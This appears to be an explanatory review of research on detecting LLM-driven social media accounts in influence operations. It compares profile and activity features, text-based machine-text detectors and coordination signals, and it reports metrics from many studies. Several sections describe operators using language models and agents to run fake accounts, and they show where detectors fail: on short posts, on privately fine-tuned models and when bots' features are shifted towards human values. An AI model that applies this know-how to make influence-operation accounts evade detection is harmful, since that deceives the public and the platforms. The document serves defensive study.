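# Account behaviour versus text in detecting LLM-driven accounts in influence operations

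## What is being compared, and how is it scored?

A social bot is a social media account that software controls wholly or in part. Researchers and platforms have tried to detect these accounts for well over a decade, mostly by training programs on examples of bots and people. They have used both an account's text and its profile and behaviour, and for years the profile and behaviour were more useful. Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind ChatGPT and its rivals, now let an operator give every account its own voice and avoid ever posting the same sentence twice. Several research groups have measured whether an account's profile and behaviour still identify it better than its text does. Their results appear contradictory because the studies measured different kinds of behaviour and differed in whether they judged a post, an account or a whole network.

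### Bots, language models and influence operations

There is no agreed definition of a social bot. *Exploring social bots* (2024) compared published definitions and found that they share little beyond "a certain degree of automation". *Twitter Spam and False Accounts Prevalence, Detection and Characterization* (2022) reserves the term for accounts that software controls "predominantly or completely", while *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet* (Yang and Menczer, 2023) requires only partial control. As *Social Bots* (2017) pointed out, some definitions exclude a class of accounts that others include. The broader definition is more useful because operators mix automation with manual work. But an account run entirely by hand is not a bot, even if it is deceptive. According to *Unpacking the Social Media Bot* (2018), a surprising number of journalists and researchers apply the word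 to such accounts, and press coverage of "Russian bots" often groups them with automated ones.

An LLM-driven account is one whose posts, and sometimes whose actions, come from a language model. How much the model controls varies widely. In the campaign described in OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), people ran the accounts and used ChatGPT mainly to write posts and comments promoting a sham think tank, whose articles they had largely copied from real scholars. Operators in OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) also asked the model for code to automate logins and manage interactions on several platforms. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes a commercial service with over 100 accounts on X and Facebook, where the model wrote the replies and chose whether each account should like, share, comment on or ignore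 a given post.

In the most automated case, a model runs the account from the start. The Jerusalem Post (2026), in *NYT: State-backed, private groups used AI agents to manipulate online discourse*, summarises a New York Times investigation into AI agents, which are models that operate software without constant prompting. The agents opened fake accounts and filled in the profiles themselves. One Israeli firm, IntelEye, bought 10,000 accounts and gave agents control of them, though only about 1,000 worked; the firm says this was defensive research. The degree of automation matters for detection. If a person decides when to post, only the wording comes from the model, but if the model decides, the timing does too.

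An influence operation is a coordinated effort to sway public debate while hiding who is behind it. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, uses the term "coordinated inauthentic behavior" for much the same thing and treats fake accounts as central to it. The definition does not mention software or language models. Meta bases its enforcement on the deception, and its *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) stresses that the company removes such networks regardless of what they post.

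So the categories overlap only in part. Many bots have nothing to do with politics. *Dissecting a Social Botnet* (2016) allows for bots that support a community, for instance by explaining its cultural norms, and the fox8 botnet that Yang and Menczer studied mostly pushed cryptocurrency content. Honest people also post machine-written text. Yang and Menczer searched Twitter for the phrase "as an ai language model", a sign of ChatGPT output, and checked 100 of the accounts that had posted it. They judged that 76 were probably humans sharing text ChatGPT had written. A detector could correctly flag the text from all 100 accounts as machine-written, but anyone who concluded that the accounts were bots would probably be wrong about three-quarters of them.

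### Four kinds of evidence about one account

@dana_kettering07 is an invented account on a platform like X. The profile describes a nurse in Ohio, and the posts complain that data centres are driving up household electricity bills. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes a real covert campaign on the same theme, which exploited worries that real residents already had. Dana's opinion therefore can't show whether the account is genuine or part of an influence operation.

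A text-only classifier works from an account's words alone. It may count surface features such as links, hashtags, mentions and capital letters. Katyal (2026), in *Account-history features for social bot detection*, built one from 12 such counts, taken from each account's biography and a single sampled post. A text-only classifier may also estimate how predictable the wording is. Language models tend to choose more predictable words than people do, and machine-text detectors, which estimate whether a model wrote a passage, often use this difference. Dana's posts are tidy and varied, with an occasional hashtag.

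The next category is account history, which covers the facts in the profile and running totals. Dana's account is 63 days old. It has 38 followers, follows 1,150 accounts and has posted 2,520 times, or 40 times a day. Katyal's 24 account-history features include daily rates such as posts per day, the ratio of accounts followed to followers, whether the profile has a location and a photograph, and the number of digits in the handle. None of them requires reading a post. An operator cannot change the platform's record of when an account was created, but can buy an old account.

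Activity covers when an account acts and in what order. A daily average of forty posts could be a burst over breakfast or one post every 36 minutes around the clock. Dana is active during office hours in a time zone eight hours ahead of Ohio. The order of actions can be just as informative. *TRACE-Bot* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a detector for LLM-driven accounts, writes each account's timeline as a string of letters, with O for an original post, R for a repost and P for a reply, then compresses it with an ordinary file-compression program. A timeline that repeats RPP for weeks shrinks to a small fraction of its length, while a person's irregular one shrinks much less. The detector uses the compressed length and the ratio of compressed to original size as two features.

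The last type of evidence is Dana's relations to other accounts. Thirty other accounts link to the same newly registered news site within five minutes of Dana, they all follow one another, and their posts make the same argument in different words. Unexpected similarity like this is a coordination signal, and it isn't visible from Dana's profile alone. Platforms can see more of these signals than outsiders can. For example, in one scam network that Meta removed, a small number of devices connected to a disproportionately large number of accounts, which academics could not have checked with public data.

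Here, "account-behaviour features" covers both history and activity, since each describes a single account. Coordination signals are a separate category because detecting them requires at least two accounts.

### A post, an account or a group

Three verdicts are possible about Dana: a language model wrote this post, software controls this account, or these 31 accounts are working together. Each can be true while the others are false. A group verdict may also include real people. According to *TeleTwin* (Antonakaki and Ioannidis, 2026), researchers moved from judging single accounts to looking for coordination because sophisticated operations mix automated accounts with human-run ones. The study's own unit of analysis is the Telegram channel, a feed that broadcasts to subscribers. Coordination doesn't prove deception, since members of a fan club or trade union may openly share the same link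 at the same time.

The choice of evidence (text or behaviour) is separate from the choice of unit to score (a post or an account), and the two are most easily confused in "text-only" detection. Yang and Menczer ran a machine-text detector from OpenAI on single tweets. They also scored all of an account's tweets joined into one passage, and in a further test they averaged the tweet scores for each account. All three methods are text-only, but their inputs differ in quality. A single post may contain almost nothing to judge, and "thank you" and "amen" each scored over 60 on the detector's 100-point scale. Joining the posts provides more text, but it combines writing from many occasions, which Yang and Menczer suspected of misleading the detector.

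Researchers can also compare text across accounts. Antonakaki and Ioannidis test a method that turns each message into a list of numbers (an embedding) so that messages with similar meanings, such as two paraphrases of one talking point, get similar lists, even in different languages. The method uses only text, but it does not test whether a machine wrote it. If machine-text detectors fail on Dana's individual posts, that is very little evidence about whether comparing the wording of all 31 accounts would expose the group.

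### How a classifier learns

Most tools that judge single accounts are supervised classifiers, which learn from examples that someone has already labelled. Katyal used a public collection of 2,432 Twitter accounts that reviewers had sorted by hand into 1,387 humans and 1,045 bots. Software then turns each account into a row of numbers, one per feature. The researcher sets some rows aside and trains the program to find patterns in the rest. Katyal's main model, a random forest, combines the answers of 300 decision trees into one score. Each tree is a chain of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the account is younger than 200 days or follows ten times as many accounts as follow it. The program then scores the accounts that were set aside, and the researcher checks the results against the labels.

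Researchers must set some accounts aside for testing, because a program can memorise its training examples without learning anything general. Wang and colleagues train on 60% of accounts, use 20% to decide when to stop training, and test on the remaining 20%. Katyal uses five-fold cross-validation for his main comparison. He divides the accounts into five parts, trains on four, tests on the fifth, and repeats until each part has served as the test. Researchers in this field also commonly run ablations, in which they remove some of the inputs and retrain or retest to see what those inputs contributed, and cross-dataset tests, in which they train on one collection of accounts and test on another. Cross-dataset tests are harder because the second collection may contain different kinds of bots.

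All of these tests measure agreement with labels that are themselves somebody's judgement. Yang and Menczer remark that even human experts cannot easily tell what the fox8 accounts are when inspecting them one at a time.

### Counting hits and false alarms

Suppose a classifier examines 1,000 accounts, of which 200 are bots, and flags 250.

| | Flagged as bot | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
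| Bots | 150 | 50 | 200 |
| Humans | 100 | 700 | 800 |

Precision is the share of flagged accounts that are bots, here 150 of 250, or 0.60. Recall is the share of bots that the classifier flags, 150 of 200, or 0.75. The false-positive rate is the share of humans it flags, 100 of 800, or 0.125. Those 100 people are one-eighth of the humans but two-fifths of the flagged accounts. Precision depends on the base rate, the share of bots in the population, so it falls when bots are rarer even if the classifier stays the same.

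F1 combines precision and recall into one number, their harmonic mean, which sits closer to the lower of the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

For the table this gives 0.67. An F1 score is hard to interpret without knowing the proportion of bots in the test set, because a classifier can get the same score by flagging nearly every account. Wang and colleagues ran an older rule-based detector, BotRuler, on BotSim-24, a collection of simulated LLM-driven accounts. It had a recall of 0.999, a precision of 0.500 and an F1 of 0.666. Since it flagged nearly every account, the precision implies that about half of the accounts in this test must have been bots. However, Wang and colleagues describe a test set that kept the collection's original mix of 1,906 bots to 1,000 humans. On that mix, flagging every account would have given a precision of about 0.66 and an F1 of about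 0.79.

All these figures depend on a threshold, the score above which the classifier flags an account. ROC-AUC, which needs no threshold, is the chance that a randomly chosen bot scores higher than a randomly chosen human. Say two bots score 0.9 and 0.4 and two humans score 0.6 and 0.1. The bot scores higher in three of the four bot-human pairs, so the ROC-AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A value below 0.5 means that the classifier tends to rank humans as more bot-like than bots; Katyal lowered a text classifier's ROC-AUC to 0.466 by shifting the bots' text features towards human values. Because ROC-AUC depends only on the ranking, it does not measure how many people a platform would wrongly flag at its chosen threshold.

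### What "behavioural" means

Scoring is fairly standard across this literature, but the meaning of "behavioural" varies, so a claim that behaviour beats text can mean quite different things from paper to paper.

Katyal calls all 24 of his account-history features behavioural, but they include the digits in a handle and the presence of a photograph, and none records the hour of a post or the order of actions. TRACE-Bot also has a "behavioural channel", but Wang and colleagues feed it profile numbers, the compressed letter strings and the scores two machine-text detectors gave the account's posts. Their "textual channel" uses the text of the profile, not the posts. Removing the behavioural channel to test how well text does alone therefore removes most of the evidence from the posts.

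Meta uses "behavioural" in yet another sense. In the engagement-bait case, its behavioural signals were coordination patterns, clusters of devices and the path that led victims to payments off the platform. The same report describes more than 575,000 dormant Facebook accounts that their makers apparently meant to use later in scams. Meta writes that accounts like these don't produce the usual behavioural signals, and that the clues that exposed them included names a native Hindi speaker would be unlikely to use. Katyal, by contrast, counts the structure of an account's name as a behavioural feature.

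## Why did account features beat wording before language models?

During the 2010s, researchers who built Twitter bot detectors came to rely more on an account's profile and activity than on the wording of its posts. The evidence for this was weaker than its reputation suggests. In some of the best-known detectors, researchers combined both kinds of evidence and never tested them separately. In the closest comparison on whole accounts, text ranked a close second, and on single tweets it ranked first.

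### Early spam bots

Early researchers mostly looked for spammers. For *Detecting Spammers on Social Networks* (2010), Stringhini, Kruegel and Vigna created 900 decoy profiles, 300 each on Facebook, MySpace and Twitter. The decoys accepted every friend request, and the researchers logged what the profiles received for about a year. Of the 397 accounts that contacted the Twitter decoys, 361 were spammers.

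Stringhini and colleagues derived six features from these accounts: the ratio of accounts followed to followers, the share of messages with links, the similarity of an account's messages to one another, how often the same first names recurred among its friends, the number of messages sent and the number of friends. They trained a random forest on 500 spam and 500 legitimate Twitter profiles, leaving out the first-name feature because it did not help on Twitter. In cross-validation, the classifier had a false-positive rate of about 2.5% and missed about 3% of spammers. Over three months it then flagged 15,932 of 135,834 live profiles. Twitter judged 75 of those to be mistakes and deleted the rest. However, two of the features, link share and message similarity, come from the messages, and the researchers did not test text and account features separately.

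Chu, Gianvecchio and colleagues (2012), in *Detecting Automation of Twitter Accounts*, came closer to a comparison. They hand-labelled 2,000 humans, 2,000 bots and 2,000 "cyborgs", their word for accounts that mix manual and automated posting. Their classifier combined the timing of posts, a spam filter that read the text, and account properties such as the software used for posting and the ratio of followers to accounts followed. It classified 96% of accounts correctly and never confused humans with bots, so every error involved the cyborg class.

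When each feature was tried alone, timing did best, with 82.8% accuracy, and the share of posts with links got 74.9%. Guessing among three equal classes would get 33%. Timing was measured by its entropy, which is low when the gaps between posts are predictable and high when they are irregular. A program that posts every 30 minutes has very low entropy, while someone who posts three times over lunch and then not until Thursday has much higher entropy.

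The spam filter scored below timing, so an activity feature beat wording here. But the filter was a weak test of wording because it only looked for word pairs typical of known spam. Most of the bots that the system misclassified had evaded detection with vague lines such as "you should check it out since it's really awesome" followed by a link. Chu and colleagues also counted the share of posts with links as an account property, although it measures what the posts contain.

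### Botometer

Botometer, a public tool from Indiana University first released in 2014 as BotOrNot, gives any Twitter account a score between 0 and 1 for how much it resembles known bots. The version described in *Online Human-Bot Interactions* (Varol, Ferrara and colleagues, 2017) downloaded up to 200 of the account's recent tweets and up to 100 tweets that mentioned it, turned them into 1,150 features and passed these to a random forest.

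The features fell into six classes:

- **Profile data:** account age, name length, follower counts, and how many tweets, retweets and replies the account had produced.
- **Contacts:** the age, popularity and languages of the accounts it retweeted or mentioned, and of those that retweeted or mentioned it.
- **Networks:** the shape of the webs that retweets, mentions and shared hashtags formed.
- **Timing:** the gaps between consecutive tweets, retweets and mentions.
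- **Content:** the number and variety of words per tweet, and the proportions of verbs, adjectives and other parts of speech.
- **Sentiment:** scores for happiness, emotional intensity and use of emoticons.

Varol and colleagues trained the model on about 15,000 bots and 16,000 humans from an older collection, which other researchers had gathered with decoy accounts. Its ROC-AUC in cross-validation was 0.95. They then trained a separate model on each class of features. Profile data did best, but content also had a ROC-AUC above 0.9. The other classes were above 0.8.

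This is the most direct evidence from the period, but it is modest. Profile data must have beaten content by less than 0.1, and the content features were shallow statistics that did not measure what a tweet meant or how well it read. Content also did better than timing, which had been the best feature in the single-feature test by Chu and colleagues. Varol and colleagues limited their conclusion about the value of profile data and content to "simple bots".

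For a harder test, the researchers sampled 3,000 active accounts from across the whole range of bot scores and had volunteers label them. The original model's ROC-AUC fell to 0.85 on these accounts, then recovered to 0.94 once they were added to the training data. The model also tended to give high bot scores to people who tweeted in several languages, so the researchers added a version that ignored language-dependent features.

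### Why a history is worth more than a post

The usual explanation, that early bots posted from templates, at high rates and on young accounts, is largely right about the templates but mostly wrong about the rates. Of the 534 spam bots that Stringhini and colleagues identified, 416 put spam in every message, but most of the 534 sent fewer than 20 messages in total, probably to avoid attention. Chu and colleagues also found that bots had posted fewer tweets than humans overall, because they alternated bursts of activity with long dormancy. Account age did little to separate the two groups, since Twitter was growing very quickly and 80% of the humans in that study had accounts dating from 2009, compared with nearly 95% of the bots.

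A better explanation is that account features summarise many actions, while a post is a single action. In the data from Chu and colleagues, bots averaged 97 links per 100 tweets and humans 29. If those averages are the chance that any one tweet has a link, and bots and humans are equally common, then a tweet with a link has a 77% chance of coming from a bot, which is weak evidence. But a human would post ten tweets with links in a row only about four times in a million, while a bot would do so about 74% of the time. Real people vary more than this, and some share a news story in every tweet, but weak evidence still becomes strong as it accumulates. This is also true of text, which helps to explain why Botometer's content features, computed over up to 200 tweets, did so well.

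Account history was especially useful because it was harder to disguise than wording. A spammer needs an audience, and the easy way to get one is to follow a lot of strangers and hope that some follow back. Few do, and about 60% of the bots in the same data followed more accounts than they had followers. Some operators hid this by unfollowing anyone who did not follow back, but that takes time and limits the bot's reach. Spammers disguised their wording with much less effort by padding their feeds with proverbs, which real people had written.

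*Deep Neural Networks for Bot Detection* (Kudugunta and Ferrara, 2018) shows how much the unit of judgement matters. Its dataset contained 3,474 human accounts and 4,912 bots, with nearly 12 million tweets between them. To judge whole accounts, the study used ten profile facts, including the numbers of tweets, followers and likes and whether the profile still had its default design. A random forest reached a ROC-AUC of 0.984 from these alone. Another model reached 0.998 with resampling, which creates extra examples of the rarer class and removes ambiguous cases. The first figure is safer, since removing ambiguous cases can make the problem look easier than it is.

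They then judged single tweets, and text beat metadata (data about a post or account other than its words). The metadata consisted of the tweet's counts of retweets, replies, likes, hashtags, links and mentions. The best model using only these counts had a ROC-AUC of 0.777, or 0.907 with resampling. A neural network using only the tweet's words reached 0.957, and adding the counts raised this to just 0.964.

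Kudugunta and Ferrara found that tweet text alone predicted bots well on this dataset, contrary to the accepted view they had started from. But the bots came from only three campaigns, so the network may have learned those campaigns' topics in addition to how bots write. They did not test how well text classifies whole accounts. Their 0.984 for profiles and 0.957 for text are not comparable, because the profile model used a summary of an account's whole history and the text model used one tweet of at most a few dozen words.

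### Detection from the profile alone

*Scalable and Generalizable Social Bot Detection through Data Selection* (Yang, Varol and colleagues, 2019) leaves out posts and uses 20 features from the profile record that Twitter attached to every tweet. They include follower and tweet counts, those counts divided by the account's age, the length of the biography, the number of digits in the handle, and the probability of the handle's letter pairs, which exposes random strings such as "xqzv83kd". Age is not a feature by itself because including it made the model less accurate. The main advantage was speed. Twitter's limits allowed a Botometer user to check 43,200 accounts a day, while someone who needed only profiles could check 8.6 million.

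The team gathered every public collection of labelled accounts it could find, picked eight, trained models on 247 combinations of those eight, and tested the models on collections left out of training. The table gives ROC-AUC for Botometer, for the best profile-only model, and for a profile-only model trained on all eight collections, as Botometer was.

| Test | Botometer | Best profile-only model | Profile-only, same training data as Botometer |
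|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-validation | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Self-declared bots and verified humans | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| 2018 US midterm elections | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.83 |
| Accounts sampled by follower count | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Italian retweeters | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.57 |

The best profile-only model beat Botometer on three of the four unseen collections, but its lead came from a better choice of training data. The last column shows that when both were trained on the same data, the 20 profile features did worse than Botometer's thousand or so on every test. The table cannot show how much the text contributed, because Botometer's extra features also covered networks and timing, and Yang and colleagues never tested text separately.

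Performance on unfamiliar bots was also very uneven. On the Italian retweeters, the best profile-only model trained on other bots was not much better than guessing. A model trained on part of that collection and tested on the rest reached a ROC-AUC of 0.87, so the profiles did contain useful information that the first model had not learned to use.

### Digital DNA

Profile counts don't record the order in which an account acts. Cresci, Di Pietro and colleagues (2016) used that order and almost nothing else in *DNA-inspired online behavioral modeling and its application to spambot detection*. They wrote each timeline as a string of letters, as TRACE-Bot did a decade later. Their letters were A for an original tweet, T for a reply and C for a retweet. Twitter supplied at most 3,200 tweets per account, which capped the length of each string. They called the strings "digital DNA" and searched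 them with algorithms of the kind biologists use on genomes.

The search looks for the longest unbroken run of letters that a given number of accounts have in common. Here are five invented accounts with ten actions each:

| Account | Actions |
|---|---|
| Bot 1 | CCACCACCTA |
| Bot 2 | TCCACCACCA |
| Bot 3 | ACCACCACCT |
| Human 1 | ATACTTAACA |
| Human 2 | TTATCATATT |

The longest run that any two accounts share is nine letters (CCACCACCT, in bots 1 and 3). Three accounts share a run of eight, CCACCACC, but the longest run shared by four accounts, or by all five, is only two letters. The method finds a sharp drop like this and flags the accounts that share the run just before it, in this case the three bots. It needs no labelled examples, because it relies only on the assumption that accounts run by software resemble one another more than accounts run by people do.

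Real botnets produced far longer matches. In one group of almost 1,000 bots, 400 accounts shared a run of 774 actions. Cresci and colleagues mixed this group with an equal number of human accounts, and the method found the bots with a precision of 0.982 and a recall of 0.972, for an F1 of 0.977. On a second group, which advertised Amazon products, it had perfect precision and a recall of 0.858, for an F1 of 0.923.

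Another alphabet recorded what each tweet contained, such as a link, a hashtag, a picture or plain text. The matches were much shorter, and for the Amazon group they no longer separated bots from humans. This suggests that the order of actions identifies bots better than the type of content does, but neither alphabet recorded wording.

Digital DNA can classify an account only by comparing it with others, so it detects signs of coordination, whereas TRACE-Bot measures repetition within a single account.

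### Social spambots

The two botnets in those tests were part of a problem that threatened any method that judges accounts one at a time. During the 2014 mayoral election in Rome, a marketing firm working for one of the candidates ran almost 1,000 automated accounts. Each had a stolen photograph, a short biography, a location and thousands of followers, most of them real people. The accounts posted a few times a day, mainly quotations from famous people. But whenever the candidate tweeted, they all retweeted him within minutes. Dozens of people tried to start conversations with them.

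In *The Paradigm-Shift of Social Spambots*, Cresci, Di Pietro and colleagues (2017) called such accounts "social spambots" and tested whether people and Twitter could spot them. They recruited 247 Twitter users through a crowdsourcing site, had at least three of them judge each account, and took the majority verdict. These verdicts were correct for 91% of traditional spambots and 92% of genuine accounts, but only 24% of social spambots. Twitter had also missed most of them, since over 95% of the accounts in each of three social-spambot groups were still live years after their creation, about the same share as for genuine users.

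Existing detectors also struggled. The table gives the recall and the false-positive rate (FPR) of five of them on the Rome and Amazon botnets.

| Detector | Rome: recall | Rome: FPR | Amazon: recall | Amazon: FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BotOrNot | 0.21 | 0.08 | 0.95 | 0.02 |
| Classifier using relationships, timing and automation | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.41 | 0.15 |
| Clustering, mostly on text | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
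| Clustering on links, hashtags, mentions and retweets | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0.94 | 0.09 |
| Digital DNA | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.86 | 0.00 |

The text-heavy method was close to useless, since it flagged humans about as often as bots. Cresci and colleagues attributed this to the bots' habit of posting famous quotations and retweeting genuine tweets. Bots were thus posting convincing human text years before language models could write it. But the second detector in the table, which relied on an account's relationships and activity, hardly did better on the Rome botnet. Both successful methods looked for groups of similar accounts, although one worked only after the team replaced its clustering algorithm.

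In *Social Fingerprinting*, a longer account of digital DNA, Cresci, Di Pietro and colleagues (2017) concluded that these bots could no longer be distinguished from genuine accounts one at a time. The volunteers and some existing detectors could not tell them apart, but the general claim was too strong. Kudugunta and Ferrara used ten profile facts to identify bots from the same collection, including both the Rome and the Amazon groups, with a ROC-AUC of 0.984. Their model almost certainly did better because it was trained on other members of the same botnets, while BotOrNot was trained on a much older generation of bots. The profiles did differ from those of genuine users, but nobody could have known which differences to look for until someone had found part of the botnet. Some of those differences may also reflect how the researchers collected the accounts. For a platform facing a new operation,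 the 2017 conclusion is therefore more relevant, and it is a good reason to compare accounts with one another.

### How strong was the finding?

Before 2023, the case for using account history over text was moderately strong for simple bots and weak for sophisticated ones. Ten or twenty profile facts could identify familiar kinds of bots almost perfectly. They were also easy to collect and worked in any language, which was often reason enough to prefer them in practice. The evidence that they contained more information than an account's posts was much weaker. It came mainly from Botometer, where text was a close second, and from comparisons in which the text-based method was a spam filter or a set of word counts.

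Better text models were appearing by the end of the decade. *Twitter Bot Detection Using Bidirectional Long Short-term Memory Neural Networks* (2020) treated bot detection as classifying tweets by their content alone. But none of the comparisons described here tested a strong text model, given all of an account's posts, against the same account's history.

Every kind of single-account detector continued to struggle with bots unlike those in its training data. *Generalizable Social Bot Detection via Multi-Granularity Summarization and Domain-Invariant Learning* (2026) still treats this problem as a central difficulty, and adds that language models have helped bots imitate people's behaviour as well as their language.

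## How well can text alone expose an LLM-driven account?

Text classifiers in the 2010s mostly learned what bots posted about and how often they repeated themselves. Machine-text detectors instead look for signs of a language model in the wording. They work well when they have a few hundred words from a familiar model. They often do little better than chance on a single short post from an unfamiliar model, though averaging over an account's posts can recover much of the lost accuracy. Even a correct result doesn't show whether the account is deceptive, because many honest people now post model-written text.

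### Measuring predictability

A language model writes one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. It assigns a probability to every possible next token and usually picks one of the most probable, so its wording tends to be predictable. A detector can measure this predictability by running a passage through its own language model and checking how probable each token was.

*GLTR* (Gehrmann, Strobelt and Rush, 2019) introduced an early tool for detecting machine-generated text. The tool uses a language model to calculate each word's probability, its rank among the candidates, and the entropy of the prediction, which is low when a few words hold most of the probability. It colours each word by rank, with green for the model's top 10 candidates, yellow for the top 100, red for the top 1,000 and purple for the rest. A passage from GPT-2, OpenAI's model at the time, came out almost entirely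 green and yellow, while a newspaper article had far more red and purple. Across the samples, people used words outside the top 100 about 2.4 times as often as the machines did. Thirty-five students classified 54% of texts correctly without the colours and 72% with them.

Raw predictability is a crude measure, because some subjects are predictable whoever writes about them. Bao, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Fast-DetectGPT*, dealt with this by comparing each passage with the alternatives that were available at the same points:

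1. At each position, the detector keeps the preceding text fixed and draws alternative tokens from a language model's predictions, 10,000 by default.
2. It calculates the log probability of the real passage and of each set of alternatives.
3. It measures how far the real passage stands above the average alternative, in standard deviations.

As a formula, the score of a passage x is

d(x) = (log p(x) − μ) ÷ σ

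where log p(x) is the log probability of the passage, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation for the alternatives. If a passage has a log probability of −400 and the alternatives average −430 with a standard deviation of 10, the score is 3. Bao and colleagues found that machine-written passages typically scored around 3 and human ones close to 0.

The detector ideally uses the same model that wrote the passage. Under that condition, it averaged a ROC-AUC of 0.99 on news, encyclopedia text and fiction from five open models. For ChatGPT and GPT-4, whose probabilities were not available, it used a stand-in model and scored 0.93. Binoculars, a related detector that appears in many later studies, compares the predictions of two stand-in models and does not need the one that wrote the text.

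### Trained classifiers and watermarks

Other detectors learn from labelled examples, as the account classifiers do, but use the text itself as input. Researchers usually take a small language model such as RoBERTa and further train it on passages marked "human" or "machine". Commercial products work the same way at a larger scale. According to *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026), the detection company Pangram improves its classifier by adding hard-to-classify examples to the training data. A trained classifier can pick up differences that nobody thought to specify, but some of them may exist only in its training data.

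A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that a model's operator adds as the model generates text. In one common design, a secret key splits the vocabulary in half at every step, and the model chooses more often from the favoured half. Anyone with the key can then count the favoured tokens. If they make up 70% of a watermarked passage, a 200-token passage contains 140 of them, and unwatermarked text of that length would contain at least that many by chance roughly once in a hundred million passages. A 20-token post would contain 14, and at least that many would appear by chance almost 6% of the time.

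Watermarks also depend on the cooperation of whoever runs the model, since anyone can run an open model on their own machine without adding one. Radivojevic, Chou and colleagues (2024) make this point in *Human Perception of LLM-generated Text Content in Social Media Environments* and add that stronger watermarks degrade the text. Although a watermark is good evidence that a model wrote a post, the lack of one is not evidence that a person did.

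### Why a post is harder than an essay

Posts are short, so they give detectors very little to measure. Fast-DetectGPT divides a total summed over the tokens by the random variation in that total. The total grows in proportion to length and the variation grows with the square root of length, so the score also grows with the square root. Other things being equal, a style that scores 3 over 200 tokens would score about 1 over 22 tokens, where human and machine scores overlap heavily.

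Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues measured the effect in *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content* (2026). They paired 73,521 real Reddit and Telegram messages in 17 languages with messages from two open models. The table gives ROC-AUC for single posts. The last column shows results for a RoBERTa-type classifier they trained on other users' messages from the same dataset.

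| Length of post | Fast-DetectGPT | Binoculars | Trained classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 50 characters | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.92 |
| 50 to 150 characters | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.98 |
| Over 150 characters | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.99 |

Detection also depends on the kind of post. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) tested how well detectors could distinguish real Reddit posts and replies from ones written by four language models. Fast-DetectGPT had a ROC-AUC of 0.875 to 0.966 on posts, depending on the model, but only 0.552 to 0.794 on replies. Binoculars did better on replies, with 0.939 for GPT-4o and 0.850 for Claude Sonnet 4, but only 0.698 for GLM-5.2, the one 2026 model in the test. The study scored only texts of at least 200 characters, which left out the hardest cases. More than half of the real comments in its question-and-answer communities and nearly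 three-quarters of those in its comparison communities were too short to qualify.

Classifiers trained on news articles and essays do worse on informal conversation. La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli (2025) chose Fast-DetectGPT for their Reddit study, *Machines in the Crowd?*, partly because of this problem. *CrisisFake* (2026), a test of detectors on disaster posts, cites the MultiSocial dataset as evidence that the choice of platform also affects how well a detector transfers. MultiSocial covers 22 languages, five platforms and seven generating models.

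Many detectors are also weak outside English. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, found that Binoculars caught only 15% of the machine-written passages in a multilingual benchmark, so they used it only on English pages. Versions of Binoculars rebuilt with multilingual models, such as the one by Trokhymovych and colleagues, may do better. Their own classifier had a ROC-AUC of at least 0.93 in 16 of its 17 languages, but only 0.73 in Chinese.

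### Known models and unreleased ones

A defender rarely knows which model an operation uses. In *When Detection Fails*, Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2025) tested how much this matters for political posts. They took 11,000 tweets on 11 contentious topics, including abortion, Brexit and the war in Ukraine, all from before March 2022 so that few, if any, would be machine-written. They generated 505,159 more tweets on the same topics with two OpenAI models and two of Meta's Llama models. Some came from the public versions of these models, and others from versions with the kind of extra training an operator would keep private.

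The researchers tried ten detectors, including Fast-DetectGPT, Binoculars, OpenAI's older RoBERTa classifier and the commercial product GPTZero. In the ideal case, the defender could train the RoBERTa classifier on labelled posts from the exact model under test. In the more realistic case, the defender had to use each detector as supplied. The table gives accuracy on equal numbers of human and machine tweets, so guessing would score 0.50.

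| Model that wrote the tweets | RoBERTa trained on that model's tweets | GPTZero as supplied | Binoculars as supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, public | 0.999 | 0.945 | 0.569 |
| GPT-4o, private version | 0.716 | 0.494 | 0.499 |
| Llama-3-8B, public | 0.992 | 0.912 | 0.737 |
| Llama-3-8B, private version | 0.803 | 0.499 | 0.565 |

GPTZero did very well on tweets from the public models tested, but no better than chance on tweets from the private ones. Training a classifier on public GPT-4o tweets didn't help either, as it was only 50.5% accurate on tweets from the private version.

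Dawkins and colleagues conclude that detection isn't feasible without the exact private model, even for a defender who has a closely related one, but their results are a little more encouraging. For the private GPT-4o, a classifier trained on tweets from a related model was 69% accurate, compared with 72% for one trained on tweets from the private model itself. For one of the small Llama models, the drop was larger, from 86% to 78%. But the related models were trained on the same pool of tweets as the private ones, and a real defender would have to guess what an operator had used.

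People did no better than the software. In an experiment with 250 participants, accuracy was 61% for tweets from public GPT-4o and 54% for those from the private version. Radivojevic and colleagues showed threads that mixed human and LLM-written replies to 1,095 people, who identified the posts correctly only 42% of the time.

These results all concern single posts in English, and the models involved are no longer current. They are a good reason to distrust a detector's verdict on one tweet, but the study did not test how well the same detectors would do with fifty tweets from one account.

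### Detectors in 2026

Trokhymovych and colleagues trained the classifier with the highest 2026 score on short posts. Its ROC-AUC was 0.969 across all lengths, while existing detectors scored between 0.60 and 0.70 on the same messages. However, the same two models generated the training and test messages, so this test was close to the ideal case in *When Detection Fails*. On single posts from the fox8 botnet, which the classifier was not trained on, its ROC-AUC was about 0.71.

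Older classifiers' scores fell just as much on new data. One trained on MultiSocial scored 0.974 on that dataset and 0.700 on the new messages. Another, OSM-Det, scored 0.999 on its original dataset and 0.603 on the new messages, though its training data was only in English.

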